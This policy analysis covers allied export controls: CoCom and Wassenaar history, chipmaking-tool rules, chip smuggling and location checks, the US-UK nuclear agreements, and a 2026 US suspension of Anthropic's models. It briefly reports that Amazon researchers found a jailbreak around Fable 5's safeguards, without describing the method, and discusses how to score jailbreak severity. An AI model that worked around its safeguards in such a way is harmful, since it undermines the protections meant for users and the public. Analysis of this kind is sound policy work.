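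Norwegian police found that French, British, Italian and West German firms had also sold the Soviets 140 advanced milling machines with Kongsberg controls over ten years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway*. Toshiba claimed that Soviet shipyards already had French machines for this work. The company had an interest in saying so, but the Norwegian findings make the claim plausible. If Toshiba was right, Congress punished only two of the many companies that had caused the loss.

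### The Wassenaar Arrangement

After the Cold War, CoCom's members replaced it with the Wassenaar Arrangement, a looser and larger group that began work in 1996. It has 42 members, but China has never joined. Russia was among the first members because Western governments hoped to involve a major arms seller in restraining sales to unstable regions.

| | CoCom | Wassenaar Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
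| Aim | Deny strategic goods to communist states | Discourage destabilising build-ups of arms, without naming a target |
| Changing the lists | Every member must agree | Every member must agree |
| Licensing a listed item | Any member could block an embargoed sale | Each member decides for itself |
| Russia | Target | Member |

Wassenaar members tell each other about certain licences they have refused. If one member approves a sale that another refused in the past three years, it should notify the rest within 60 days. The notice lets them see when another member has undercut them, but the exporter may have shipped the goods by then.

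Getting every member to agree also becomes harder as a group grows. If each member independently has a 95 percent chance of accepting a proposal, ten members all accept it about 60 percent of the time, 17 members about 42 percent and 42 members about 12 percent. These odds are too pessimistic for ordinary proposals, because governments bargain, but too optimistic when one member has a reason to object to everything. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) note in *Governing dual-use technologies* that other states have accused Russia of blocking updates to the lists.

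Since Russia's full invasion of Ukraine in 2022, like-minded members have got around this by adopting the blocked items separately. Each government puts the same entry on its national list and licenses exports under its own law. Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Spain and others have done so for items such as quantum computers and chipmaking tools. In September 2025 the European Commission added a group of these items to the EU's common list, which reduced the differences between national lists that exporters had to deal with.

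When the United States joined in September 2024, it added an incentive by letting American exporters send the new items without a licence to countries that have adopted equivalent controls. The exemption applies item by item, so a government that controls quantum computers but not chipmaking tools gets easier trade only in quantum computers. Like the AUKUS exemption, it offers governments a clear reward for a specific change in the law.

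Parallel national lists have two weaknesses. Governments adopt them at different times, and no government has promised to respect another's refusals. An alliance could require a member to consult before approving a sale that another member has refused. The two governments might have 30 days to agree, after which the member considering the sale could approve it but would have to give its reasons to the whole group. Under this rule, France would have had to explain its sales of presses, and the United States could not have blocked French trade indefinitely.

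### Controls on chipmaking equipment

The closest recent equivalent of CoCom is an understanding between the United States, the Netherlands and Japan, which make most of the world's advanced chipmaking equipment. The Dutch government has not let ASML ship its extreme ultraviolet machines to China since 2019. In October 2022 the United States went much further by restricting exports to China of American tools for making advanced chips. American toolmakers complained that Dutch and Japanese rivals could take their customers.

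The three governments reached an understanding in January 2023 but did not publish it. Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of equipment in July, and the Netherlands did the same for some of ASML's older immersion machines in September. These machines use deep ultraviolet light and can also make quite advanced chips, though less efficiently. The Dutch government extended the requirement to two more models in September 2024 and to some measuring equipment in April 2025.

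Chinese factories had almost a year to buy machines between the American rule and the Dutch one. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 14 percent in 2022 to 29 percent in 2023. ASML attributed much of the rise to a backlog of old orders, so the figures do not show how much was stockpiling. Still, a group that wants to prevent stockpiling should have its members' rules take effect on the same day.

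In December 2024 the United States claimed control over certain chipmaking tools that foreign companies make abroad with American technology. It exempted more than 30 countries, including the Netherlands and Japan, which could still decide on their own companies' exports. South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore were not exempt. The US Bureau of Industry and Security used the rule partly as a threat, since countries with adequate controls of their own could escape it.

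American pressure has continued in other forms. In August 2025 BIS announced that it would end the standing permission for the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix to bring American tools into their Chinese factories. It later replaced that permission with yearly approvals, which left both companies more dependent on American decisions.

### The MATCH Act and the argument over extraterritorial control

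A bill before Congress, the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, would add a deadline to this pressure. *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026) describes the Senate version. American officials would have 150 days to negotiate comparable controls with allies, with a possible 90-day extension. If they failed and further delay would seriously harm US security, the Commerce Department would have to restrict the foreign equipment.

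The bill would also cover repairs, software updates and technical support for machines at designated Chinese factories. ASML's customers rely on these services to keep machines running, and a supplier can stop providing them even after delivery, when it can no longer recall the machine.

The Dutch government told Politico that such extraterritorial measures were "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). It mainly argues that each country is responsible for its own security policy and therefore for its own export controls. Germany has also objected.

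IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that up to $9 billion of sales are at risk. ASML expects China to provide about 20 percent of its sales in 2026, down from 29.1 percent in 2025. Its finance chief argues that further restrictions would push China to develop its own machines faster. That could happen, but China has been trying to build them for years under the existing restrictions, so the added effect is hard to judge.

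European politicians also see a double standard. Freedom Bunker's *America's China Chip Crackdown Pits US Security Hawks Against Dutch Tech Giant* (2026) quotes a Dutch lawmaker who complains that Washington would block European chipmaking machines from China while letting some American firms sell AI chips there. American officials could answer that a lithography machine is the more dangerous export because it can make chips for many years. But they would find it easier to ask the Dutch to give up sales if American companies were giving up sales too.

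The bill's supporters reply that Chinese companies can get around American controls by buying comparable foreign equipment, and that American toolmakers lose business when this happens. This is the Cyril Bath problem again, and the Dutch argument about sovereignty does not solve it. Supporters also point out that the bill puts negotiation first. But a government that expects Washington to overrule it has less reason to build a good export office, and the United States cannot inspect Dutch companies without Dutch help.

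In late November 2026 the outcome was still open. A sponsor's office expected Congress to include the bill in the annual defence act, and the Dutch foreign minister said he was working to stop it from passing. A better bargain for both sides would give the Netherlands a vote on the common list and promise it an exemption for as long as it enforced that list.

### How many chips reach China

Chipmaking machines are large, few and easy to trace. AI chips are small and numerous, and estimates of smuggling vary enormously.

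In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because they worked from press reports and other public evidence and had to make assumptions about unreported cases.

In July 2025, the Financial Times used a narrower method, drawing on sales contracts, company filings and interviews, and concluded that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. At about half a million dollars for an eight-chip server, that is roughly 16,000 chips. The same rate over a year would give 64,000, which is within Grunewald and Fist's range. The Financial Times total is a minimum, though, because it covers only the sellers its reporters found. The press claim that a single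 network moved 240,000 chips exceeds the median estimate for all smuggling in 2024, which is a reason for caution about both numbers.

Prosecutions provide firmer evidence about particular schemes. In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion worth of technology to China. If an eight-chip server cost $400,000, that sum would buy about 50,000 chips. One of the three, the contractor Ting-Wei Sun, has since pleaded guilty, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro.

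On 1 October 2026 prosecutors announced the arrest of Greg Lui, the owner of a Californian computer company. They accuse him of smuggling servers worth more than $300 million through Malaysia and Singapore in 2023 and 2024. *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* (Tom's Hardware) reports both his arrest and Taiwan's indictment of nine people over Nvidia chips a month earlier. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) finds the same method of shell companies and false paperwork in four American cases.

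Court cases cannot show the total amount of smuggling, because they cover only people whom investigators caught. A rise in prosecutions could mean more smuggling or better policing. Court cases also miss trade that may be legal. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) describes a CBS News investigation which found that some Chinese-owned companies in the United States had obtained advanced chips and then leased or sold them to companies in Southeast Asia. A sale inside the United States is not an export, so a licensing officer may never hear of it.

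### The Megaspeed investigation

The Megaspeed case shows how slowly two friendly governments can act on a suspicion. American investigators opened an inquiry into Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, in 2024, and American and Singaporean officers inspected it in June 2025. The investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June, according to Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’*.

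BIS did not restrict the company until 23 November 2026, 17 months after the inspection. It then put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List, a register of foreign companies that need a licence for American goods and are normally refused one. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion and did not claim that any had occurred. No court has found that Megaspeed broke the law.

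Megaspeed says it obeys American export controls. It has hired an American law firm to count its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). Fakti's *Nvidia scandal widens* reports that the Chinese company Alibaba, which owns another of the seven firms, called that firm's listing a mistake.

Singapore has so far reached different conclusions from the United States because it is applying its own law, under which breaking an American export rule is not in itself an offence. Its police investigated Megaspeed's former chief executive and found no basis for prosecution, although they warned her and barred her from returning, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026) reports that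 Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said his government was still looking at whether the company had broken Singaporean law. If alliance members made the same conduct illegal, the same evidence could support a case in either country.

Chris McGuire, a former White House official who worked on export controls, argues that BIS failed to extend the listing to foreign-made products that depend on American technology. According to HeadTopics' *US-Sanktionen* (2026), he thinks chips made abroad could still reach Megaspeed unless another American rule covers them.

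### Site visits and customer records

In a site visit, officials go to the declared address and look for the goods. In December 2025, according to the Super Micro indictment, Sun helped set up dummy servers for an American inspector to see after the real ones had gone to China. An inspector who only counts boxes or reads labels can miss this, but would probably catch it by switching on a random sample of the servers and reading the chips' electronic IDs.

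Inspecting goods before shipment also helps. A Japanese inspector could have visited Toshiba Machine's factory and counted the axes, while no Western inspector could have entered a Soviet shipyard in 1983 to check the machines after delivery. But staffing limits such visits, and in 2025 BIS reportedly had only one export control officer for Southeast Asia and Australia. An alliance could share the work by letting any member's trained inspectors visit on behalf of all members.

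Checking customer records costs less and covers more sales. CoCom members used a paper version, in which the buyer's government certified that the goods were coming and later confirmed that they had arrived. Today, officials could compare a chipmaker's serial numbers with customs entries, resale contracts and electricity bills. A company that has supposedly installed 10,000 chips but uses hardly any power would need to explain the discrepancy.

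Of these checks, only records would reliably catch a Chinese company renting chips in a third country, because the chips stay where they should be. BIS relies on records for this purpose under its November 2026 rule. But a supplier sees only what its customer shows it, and false papers are hard to tell from real ones without comparing them with another source. Members would need to let each other search customs and company records quickly, which privacy and bank secrecy laws may prevent.

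### Chips that report their location

In 2025 BIS suggested that approved companies locate their chips by timing signals between the chips and secure servers. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so the greatest possible distance is:

distance in kilometres = (round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2) × 200

If a chip answers a server in Kuala Lumpur in 5 milliseconds, it is within 500 kilometres. Shanghai is about 3,750 kilometres away, so a chip there would need at least 37 milliseconds. A smuggler with a faster connection could keep the chip somewhat farther away, but no more than 750 kilometres, because no signal travels faster than light, at 300 kilometres a millisecond.

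The test can show that a chip is near the server but not that it is far away, because a slow reply can come from a busy network as well as from distance. It cannot reliably distinguish Malaysia from Singapore, which is about 300 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, but this hardly matters if the aim is to find chips in China.

Each chip also needs a secret key that its owner cannot copy, or another machine could respond in its place. A smuggler could disconnect the chip, but then it would stop responding and officials would know which site to visit. The test would probably have flagged the Gigabyte rack in Shanghai and the missing Super Micro servers within days. It would not detect remote rental or cover older chips that cannot run the software.

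Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had built optional software of this kind. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would make location checks compulsory for exported AI chips. Buyers may resist these checks. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over supposed back doors in its chips, and an ally might also dislike hardware that reports to a foreign company. The alliance could reduce this worry by running the test from servers in several member states and publishing the code. It should also forbid any use of the system to switch chips off.

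| Case | Site visit | Customer and shipping records | Location report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toshiba–Kongsberg | Yes, at the factory before shipment | Yes, if officials had compared the licence with the catalogue | Not available |
| Super Micro servers | Only if inspectors tested the machines | Possibly, by comparing sales and customs records | Probably |
| The shipments alleged against Lui | Possibly, at the declared destination | Possibly, if Asian customs offices had shared data | Probably, on chips able to report |
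| A Chinese company renting chips abroad | No, unless inspectors also checked the users | Yes, if the operator identified its customers honestly | No |

These are judgements about what each check could have found, since nobody ran the checks in these cases, except for the visit in which the dummy servers went undetected. Location reports should come first for new chips because they cost little and show inspectors where to go. Records should come first for cloud services.

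### Penalties on members

Penalties deter companies only if they expect their government to check for violations. CoCom could not penalise a government that ignored breaches, so Norway had little reason to employ more than its six licensing officials. An alliance could set minimum numbers of inspections and suspend some chip deliveries to members that fall short. It could then penalise neglect by counting inspections, without having to prove that a government knowingly allowed an illegal sale.

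The voting rule will determine whether members carry out a threatened penalty. If every member must agree, the offender can block it. The American committee that runs the Entity List adds companies by majority vote but removes them only unanimously, according to the Federal Register (2024). This favours caution, but in an alliance, requiring unanimity for removal would let one government keep a commercial rival's company on the list indefinitely. Members could instead add companies by majority vote and let each listing lapse after a year unless a majority renews it.

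Governments also need a reason to admit their own failures. If Japan had expected a ban on all Toshiba products as soon as it reported the propeller machines, its officials would have had a strong motive to keep quiet. A member that finds a breach, reports it promptly and prosecutes the company should keep its membership and its chip supply. The alliance should suspend only members that hide a breach or refuse to investigate one.

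## Protecting members from losing access

An alliance member can follow every rule and still lose access, because the lead state, which provides most of the technology, can unilaterally decide to stop supplying it. Junior members bear most of this risk, since they tend to contribute first and cannot take their contributions back. A junior member might help finance a data centre, sell its minerals, or remove Chinese equipment from its networks, as G42 did. The lead state supplies chips and model access month by month, so it can stop at any time. Britain faced a mild form of this problem in its dispute over the F-35's software.

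American officials recognise the danger when other countries are the suppliers. According to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), the State Department launched Pax Silica to reduce "coercive dependencies", meaning reliance on suppliers that could use their position to pressure other countries. The San Francisco Declaration also calls for coordinated action against economic coercion and supply disruptions, but it has no procedure for disruptions caused by the United States.

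The United States has cut close allies off from a sensitive technology at least twice. It stopped sharing nuclear weapons research with Britain in 1946 and took 12 years to resume fully. In June 2026 it barred foreigners from two AI models and relented after 18 days.

### The Quebec Agreement of 1943

Britain was ahead of the United States when their nuclear partnership began. In July 1941 a committee of British scientists reported that a uranium bomb was feasible, and their findings helped persuade the United States to start a full programme. President Roosevelt proposed a joint effort that October. The British hesitated, and by the time they wanted to merge the two programmes, the American one was far bigger. In January 1943 American officials restricted what they would share with Britain.

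Prime Minister Churchill appealed to Roosevelt, who agreed to restore the exchange. They signed the Quebec Agreement on 19 August 1943, with these main terms:

- Neither country would use the bomb against the other.
- Neither would use it against anyone else without the other's consent.
- Neither would give information about it to third parties without the other's consent.
- The American president would decide what commercial benefits Britain could have after the war.
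- A committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian would oversee the work.

Scientists in the two countries who worked on the same problem could exchange information fully. The committee would make separate arrangements for sharing information about the design and operation of large plants. Britain used its right of consent in July 1945, when its representatives agreed to the use of the bomb against Japan.

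In return, Britain contributed people and materials. British scientists joined the laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, that designed the bomb. In June 1944 the two governments set up a joint trust to buy uranium. The richest known ore was in the Belgian Congo, and British investors held about 30 percent of the company that mined it.

The Quebec Agreement left open what would happen to technical exchange after the war. In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill signed a private note at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home, promising that full collaboration would continue after Japan's defeat unless both countries agreed to end it. Roosevelt told almost none of his officials. After he died in April 1945, they could not find the American copy, which someone had filed among naval papers.

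### The Atomic Energy Act of 1946

In November 1945 President Truman and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada signed a memorandum calling for "full and effective cooperation" on atomic energy. Britain then asked for help building its own plants. Truman refused in April 1946, arguing that the memorandum did not oblige the United States to help.

Congress went further with the Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed on 1 August 1946. The act stopped officials from sharing information about nuclear weapons or the production of their materials with any foreign country. Even exchange for industrial purposes had to wait until Congress was satisfied that effective international safeguards existed.

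Most members of Congress voted without knowing about the Quebec Agreement. Senator Brien McMahon, the act's sponsor, reportedly told Churchill years later that there would have been no such act if he had seen the agreement. He may have said this out of politeness, because Congress had other reasons to restrict sharing. Shortly before the vote, a Soviet spy ring had come to light in Canada, and a British physicist, Alan Nunn May, had admitted passing on atomic secrets. When senior senators learned of the agreement in 1947, they were angry that a foreign government had a veto over American weapons.

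Britain still had uranium to bargain with. In 1946 Britain and the United States had agreed to split new supplies roughly equally, although only the Americans had plants that could use them. In January 1948 Britain let the United States take two years of Congo ore and gave up its right of consent. In return the Americans agreed to exchange information in nine fields, none of which covered weapons design. Britain got little for its main asset partly because it also needed American money to rebuild its economy, and some senators wanted to tie that aid to the uranium.

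### Britain's own programme and the agreement of 1958

British ministers decided in January 1947 to build an atomic bomb. William Penney, who led the design work, had been at Los Alamos, and he and his colleagues brought home a good deal of what they had learned there. They had to work out more of the plutonium production themselves, because the Americans had kept British scientists away from the plants at Hanford. Britain tested its first atomic bomb in October 1952 and a 1.8-megaton hydrogen bomb in November 1957.

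Earlier talks on restoring the exchange had collapsed in 1950, when Klaus Fuchs, a member of the British team at Los Alamos, confessed to spying for the Soviet Union. Attitudes in Washington changed after the Soviets launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957. Congress amended the law the next summer to allow exchanges on weapons design with any ally that had made "substantial progress" on weapons of its own. Only Britain qualified. Britain and the United States signed the Mutual Defence Agreement on 3 July 1958, and it is still in force.

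By then Britain had tested its own weapons, built plants to make plutonium and enriched uranium, and produced designs that American scientists wanted to see. In 1946 it had only experienced people and a share of the ore. The exchange was also now based on a law that Congress had passed with Britain in mind, rather than on a private note from a president who had since died.

Sputnik makes it hard to tell how much each of these mattered. France also wanted American help but had not tested a weapon by 1958. It tested one in 1960 and still got nothing comparable for many years. So Britain probably needed its own capability to get the agreement, but it also needed political trust.

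The agreement's terms are a good model for notice. Either country can unilaterally stop exchanging information, but only at the end of a fixed term (ten years at first, then five) and with a year's notice. The agreement did not protect purchases outside its scope. In 1960 Britain gave up its own long-range missile and planned to buy the American Skybolt. The United States cancelled Skybolt in 1962 because of its cost and failed tests, and Britain got Polaris missiles instead only after Prime Minister Macmillan pleaded with President Kennedy in person.

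### The suspension of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). He told officials to set a classified threshold for models with advanced cyber abilities. Under a voluntary framework, developers could give the government access to such models for up to 30 days before releasing them to "other trusted partners", which the government would help to choose. The order did not authorise compulsory licensing, create rights that anyone could enforce in court, or make any provision for allied governments.

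A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. As Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains, both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer, and the company gave it only to a few organisations to use for defending computer systems.

On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to either model. The letter arrived at 5:21 pm, and *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, puts the time allowed to comply at roughly 90 minutes. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality that quickly, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, while its other models kept working.

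The Commerce Department allowed a partial return of Mythos 5 on 26 June. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes a second letter from Lutnick, which let Anthropic supply the model to listed organisations and their foreign staff, and to Anthropic's own foreign staff. The controls on Fable 5 stayed in place, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Anthropic described the approved organisations as American operators and defenders of critical infrastructure. Companies in allied countries therefore had to wait, even though some allied citizens could use the model at an American employer.

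Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. In exchange, Anthropic promised to look for security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026). *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Lutnick could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

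### Official and reported reasons

Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that the official reason, given in Lutnick's letter, was a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two legal powers he relied on. One covers emerging technologies essential to national security, and the other lets BIS demand a licence when an item might reach military intelligence users in certain countries. The law firm knew of no precedent for using these powers against all foreigners.

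According to press reports and Anthropic's own account, the more specific cause was that the government learned Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Axios reports that the administration thought Anthropic had not responded seriously when Amazon raised the problem.

Anthropic disputes how serious the security concern was. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complained that the letter gave no details of the concern. The company later tested the technique and reported that weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same software flaws. Anthropic had a commercial interest in that result, but it named the models, so others could check.

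Both explanations may be true, since a foreign spy could use a jailbreak. But banning foreigners is a strange remedy for a jailbreak, which works equally well from an American account. A spy could steal such an account or open one under a false name. The order dealt with the alleged flaw only because Anthropic could not tell foreigners from Americans and had to shut everyone out.

Other parts of the government did not formally review this reasoning first, so the officials responsible for alliances had no formal chance to object. In a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026), members of the House of Representatives asked the department on 18 June whether it had followed the required interagency and public notice process. In July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one, according to S&P Global (2026).

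### The search for a trusted-partner scheme

The leaders of the G7, a group of large industrial democracies, met at Evian-les-Bains in France three days after the order. Delegates and Lutnick discussed exempting a limited number of "trusted partners" from the ban. Diplomats told Reuters that these could be countries or companies, according to The Straits Times' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models*. No European bank had access to Mythos at the time, although experts feared that attackers could use such a model against banks.

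The summit produced a promise of closer coordination and a study of how frontier models might affect financial stability and jobs. The Straits Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* reports that the trusted-partner scheme was still under discussion when the leaders left. The controls were lifted two weeks later, which removed the immediate need for such a scheme.

No government had announced a trusted-partner scheme for allied countries by early December 2026. The term remained in use for a domestic programme that gives selected companies early access to advanced models, and The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* describes uncertainty about how that programme works. The White House finished its unpublished testing framework in August, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking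 in *The Many Open Questions* whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Officials met the main AI companies on 3 December and set dates for audits and internal controls, but the milestones listed in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) do not cover access for allies.

Britain's experience that autumn suggests access still depended on personal diplomacy. Its AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before release, but British users lost the model in June along with everyone else. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American officials had reviewed them. The White House had dropped the request by 11 October, according to *US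 reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), which cites the Telegraph.

The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied for the change, and he credited a recent summit with the king for bringing ministers and technology executives together. When asked whether the arrangement would last, he said that anyone relying on another country's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. Few allies could lobby in the same way, and Britain could lose its access again without anyone breaking an agreement.

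### How allies reacted, and the American case

Some European lawmakers called the American power a "kill switch" and said the EU needed its own AI. The European Commission was already planning large computing centres and laws to support European cloud, AI and chip companies. In Britain, a group of companies including BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK announced plans for the country's first "fully sovereign frontier AI model", according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI.

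These plans will not give Europe much bargaining power soon. Britain got its nuclear agreement after testing weapons, not after announcing plans to build them, and critics think Europe is years behind the American developers. Several smaller countries might do better to build a model together.

Commission President Ursula von der Leyen took a softer line at the G7, arguing that European use of the best models benefits both Europe and the United States because each uses the other's technology and their financial systems are connected. If a successful attack on a European bank could spread to American ones, the United States has a selfish reason to keep supplying its allies, at least with defensive tools.

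Buyers can also choose other suppliers. RUSI expects restrictions to push more countries towards models with published weights, which nobody can switch off. Many of these models are Chinese. Singapore, a founder of Pax Silica, already uses Alibaba's Qwen in its national AI programme. If repeated suspensions lead other members to do the same, the United States will lose some of the influence it gets from being able to suspend access.

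American officials have a serious case for keeping the power to cut off access. On the day the controls ended, CIA Director John Ratcliffe compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons. Anthropic thinks that no developer can make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, so somebody will probably find a dangerous jailbreak after a release. Giving customers a month's notice of a cutoff would then also warn attackers a month ahead. A supplier would also offer less to a partner with weak security if it could not cut that partner off later.

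Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law, so the disagreement is mostly about who decides, on what evidence and for how long.

### Which safeguards would have helped

The table gives a judgement on whether each safeguard would have changed what happened to Britain in 1946 or to foreign users in June 2026.

| Safeguard | Britain, 1946 | Foreign users, June 2026 |
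|---|---|---|
| Notice period | No, unless it lasted years | Yes, if it lasted more than 18 days |
| Published criteria | No | Possibly |
| Appeal | No | Only if a ruling came within days |
| Locally held technology | Yes, with full plant designs | Yes, for members trusted with weights |
| Mutual dependence | Only slightly | Probably not |
| Treaty or agreement backed by a US law | Probably | Probably |

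**Notice.** Congress debated the 1946 act in public, which gave Britain months of warning, but Britain needed years to build plants. The 2026 dispute would have ended before even a month's notice ran out. In a real emergency, though, waiting a month would be reckless. An alliance could let the supplier suspend access at once but make the suspension lapse after seven days unless a more senior official renews it and gives the other members the evidence. Under this rule, somebody above the Commerce Secretary would have had to look at the Amazon report by 19 June 2026 to keep the suspension in place.

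**Criteria.** The 1946 act had a clear rule, but the rule excluded everyone. Clear criteria might have made more difference in 2026, because officials had no agreed way to judge how bad a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each one on four points:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to use
- how easily others can find it

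If Anthropic's tests were right, the Amazon technique would have scored low on the first point, because older models could do the same things. But a company should not score its own flaws. The British and American testing institutes could score them together, since both already test these models.

Criteria also need to come with reasons that allies can read. The Harvard Law Review explains that an order of this kind is a confidential notice to one company. This one became public only when Bloomberg published it four days later. Foreign governments had no right to see why their citizens had lost access.

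**Appeal.** No appeal could have overruled Congress in 1946. In 2026 a customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing that it exceeded the government's powers. The argument was reasonable, since BIS itself had advised three times between 2009 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. But the controls ended after 18 days, and lawsuits usually take much longer. A standing panel that had to decide within a week would be more useful than a lawsuit, even if its decisions were only advisory.

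**Locally held weights.** A British laboratory with its own copy of Mythos 5 could physically have kept running it in June, but doing so might have broken American law, since the order also covered re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. The supplier also cannot withdraw a local copy if one of the model's flaws proves serious, which makes this safeguard the hardest for the supplier to override and the most dangerous to offer.

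A safer version would let members keep an older model in reserve. A government could run the older model at a certified site and switch to it if the remote connection closed. In June, users who lost Fable 5 could fall back on Anthropic's earlier models, which limited the damage. Microsoft made a similar offer for ordinary software in 2025. It promised to keep copies of its code in Switzerland for European partners to use if it were ordered to suspend its services, and to fight any such order in court.

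**Mutual dependence.** The Netherlands could in theory respond to a cut-off by slowing repairs to ASML's machines in American factories, and South Korea could withhold memory chips. But factories have spare parts and stocks, so neither measure would have hurt much in 18 days, and both would have cost Dutch and Korean companies money. Britain's uranium gave it more leverage because the Americans needed it urgently, but even that secured only a limited exchange. Dependence works better as a deterrent than as a means of retaliation, provided that the official who signs the suspension order has to consider it. Requiring the State Department's agreement before any ally is suspended would help ensure this.

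**Treaty status.** The Quebec Agreement failed partly because it was secret. If the Senate had debated the agreement, it might have rejected it over the consent clause, but Congress would have known that the 1946 act broke the agreement. A treaty alone would not be enough, because a later act of Congress overrides an earlier treaty in US domestic law. The 1958 agreement was more secure because Congress had first changed the law to permit it.

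A similar law for AI could exempt named allies from sudden export orders except in a defined emergency. Lutnick could not have overridden that exemption with a letter. Congress could still repeal it, but would have to do so in public, which would give allies more than 90 minutes' warning.

Equal treatment would be another useful rule. A supplier that suspends a model because of a flaw in its safeguards should suspend it for its own citizens as well. This happened by accident in June, and the loss of American customers may have helped to end the dispute quickly. The order might have lasted much longer if Anthropic had been able to apply it only to foreigners.

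Members can also limit how much they risk by contributing in instalments. Suppose a Gulf state agrees to put $3 billion into a shared data centre in return for access to restricted models. It could pay $250 million a quarter for three years, with each payment due only if the access has continued. If it were cut off after six months, it would have paid $500 million instead of $3 billion. This would not work for every contribution. A country that removes Chinese equipment from its networks cannot easily put it back, so the supplier should deliver something of lasting value, such as chips, before asking for such a step.

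## Running a joint AI development project

A state that fears losing access to another country's models can help build one instead, but this commits it to far more than buying access would. A company that licenses a finished model has already paid for the experiments that failed. Partners who start from nothing have to share the cost of their own failed experiments, and some will want to give up sooner than others.

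The partners also face questions that a buyer can ignore. They have to decide where to put the data centres, which the host government could seize. Engineers from several countries have to work on the same code, although each country vets its people differently. The partners must decide who owns the weights, and originator control does not settle this because every member helped make the model. If each member takes a copy, nobody can stop one of them from using it recklessly, but a central body that keeps the only copy and runs it for everyone can cut a member off.

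Two European projects show how important such terms are. The members of CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, pay according to the size of their economies but have one vote each. Large states accept this partly because CERN publishes its results, so a state that loses a vote can still use them. A project that kept its AI model secret would not give outvoted members that assurance. Airbus began as a consortium of national aircraft makers that both owned it and built its parts, so each had a reason to hide its costs from the others. The partners turned it into a single company in 2001. Members that sold chips or electricity to a joint AI project would have the same conflict of interest.

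### Belfield's US-led project

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a partnership between the US government, its allies and the leading Western AI companies. The allies would include Britain, EU members such as France and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada and Australia. The companies would include Nvidia, ASML, the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, and American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The partners would jointly pay for very large computing clusters in the United States and train frontier models there.

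The partners would begin with a pilot. Because other customers would already have ordered the best chips on sale, the project would promise to buy the next generation and train one model on it. If the pilot went well, members would pay for a bigger cluster. Later they would absorb the remaining private and national projects, and chipmakers would sell their best products first, or only, to the partnership. Finally, the partnership would negotiate monitoring agreements with rival states.

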